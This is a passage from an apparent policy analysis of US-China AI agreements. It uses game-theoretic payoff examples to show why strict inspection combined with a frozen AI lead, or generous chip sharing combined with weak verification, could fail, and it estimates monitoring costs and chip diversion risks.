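| Amodei | Answers the American fear and worsens the Chinese one | Low for the United States, which can begin with evaluators at home | Partly, but needs Chinese cooperation to check China |

No proposal answers all three objections for both countries. Some could be combined. For example, Finke's right to leave would fit into Belfield's agency or the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Combining strict inspection with a frozen lead, or generous sharing with weak checks, would probably fail.

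### Strict inspection of a frozen lead

Gan's model can explain why China might refuse an agreement that froze both countries' AI models and sent equally intrusive inspectors to each, even though such an agreement might look fair.

In his main example, survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what comes afterwards is worth 4 in total. Each country expects half of that control, so avoiding catastrophe is worth 3 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Pausing lowers each country's payoff by 0.2, and racing lowers it by 0.8. A pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1. A country that secretly advances during a pause gets 3.2 if the other does not notice in time, and ends up in a race if it does. Cheating is therefore unattractive if there is at least a 32% chance that inspections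 will reveal it in time.

Suppose instead that a freeze would leave China with a fifth of the control, while it still expects half from a race. The freeze is worth 0.9 × 1.8 − 0.2, or 1.42, to China, only 0.42 more than racing. Deterring China from cheating would take an 81% chance of detection. In Gan's model, that requires 4.3 times as much monitoring as before, but China would accept only 28% of the monitoring burden it would have accepted before. If it expected less than about 8% of the control under the freeze, it would refuse even if inspections were perfect and imposed no burden.

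This result depends on China expecting to do better in a race than under the freeze. If it expected a fifth of the control either way, the freeze would be worth 1.14 more than racing, and China would have good reason to accept. Some Chinese officials might conclude from the tenfold gap in computing power that a race would gain them no more control, while others might conclude from the gap of only three months in models that they could still win.

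The freeze would also become harder to enforce. Gan assumes that data centres keep growing during a pause, so a secret programme could catch up in 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Even in his main example, where each country keeps half of the control, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost would extend the pause to almost 32 months. Yet in Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a verified pause would last from 2035 to 2040.

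Strict inspection could even erode the lead that the United States wanted to freeze, because Chinese inspectors who read an American company's code and training logs would learn methods that Chinese developers could copy. The United States would then object to revealing those methods, while China would still object to being kept behind. Remote checks would help with the American objection. The parties could address the Chinese one by setting the limit at the present American level and letting China catch up to it. If the American lead in models is only about three months, the United States would give up much less this way than by accepting a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations.

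### Generous sharing with weak checks

A leading state could make the opposite mistake by compensating its rival well without properly checking its compliance. In the earlier example, a limit brings the leader 14 and the follower 10. With Grieco's k at 3, the follower values the deal at −2 and refuses. The leader does not mind the gap, but it expects to lose 9 to undetected cheating if checks are weak, which leaves it with 5.

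The leader now offers the follower something worth 2, which brings each side's gain to 12. If it offers chips, the follower could use them to cheat, and the leader's expected loss rises to 15. If it offers money, the loss stays at 9, as long as export controls stop the follower from spending it on advanced chips. Thorough checks would lower the loss to 3 even with shared chips, but each side would lose 2 from the intrusion.

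| Offer | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing, weak checks | 5 | −2 |
| Chips, weak checks | −3 | 12 |
| Money, weak checks | 3 | 12 |
| Chips, thorough checks | 7 | 10 |

The follower would accept an agreement that shares chips with weak checks, but the leader would reject it. The invented numbers show only that this can happen, but rules the Trump administration issued in January 2026 give an idea of the scale. AI Frontiers estimates that they could let Chinese customers buy as many as 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips. If the United States offered that many as compensation and 1% went missing, the 20,000 missing chips could be used to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations within two days and a limit of 10²⁶ in about five months.

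Giving the follower more chips would also leave the United States less time to react. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up during a pause, instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Benefit sharing that closed the gap in computing power would therefore need much better checks than an agreement that kept it.

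Access to finished models carries a similar risk, because the follower could train its own models on their answers. Money is safer, though a government could put it into its domestic chip industry, and it does little to reassure a state that fears coercion. The United States could instead offer chips that stayed in jointly monitored data centres. China would then have the computing power to serve its companies and citizens, but it would have to let foreigners watch how those companies and citizens used it.
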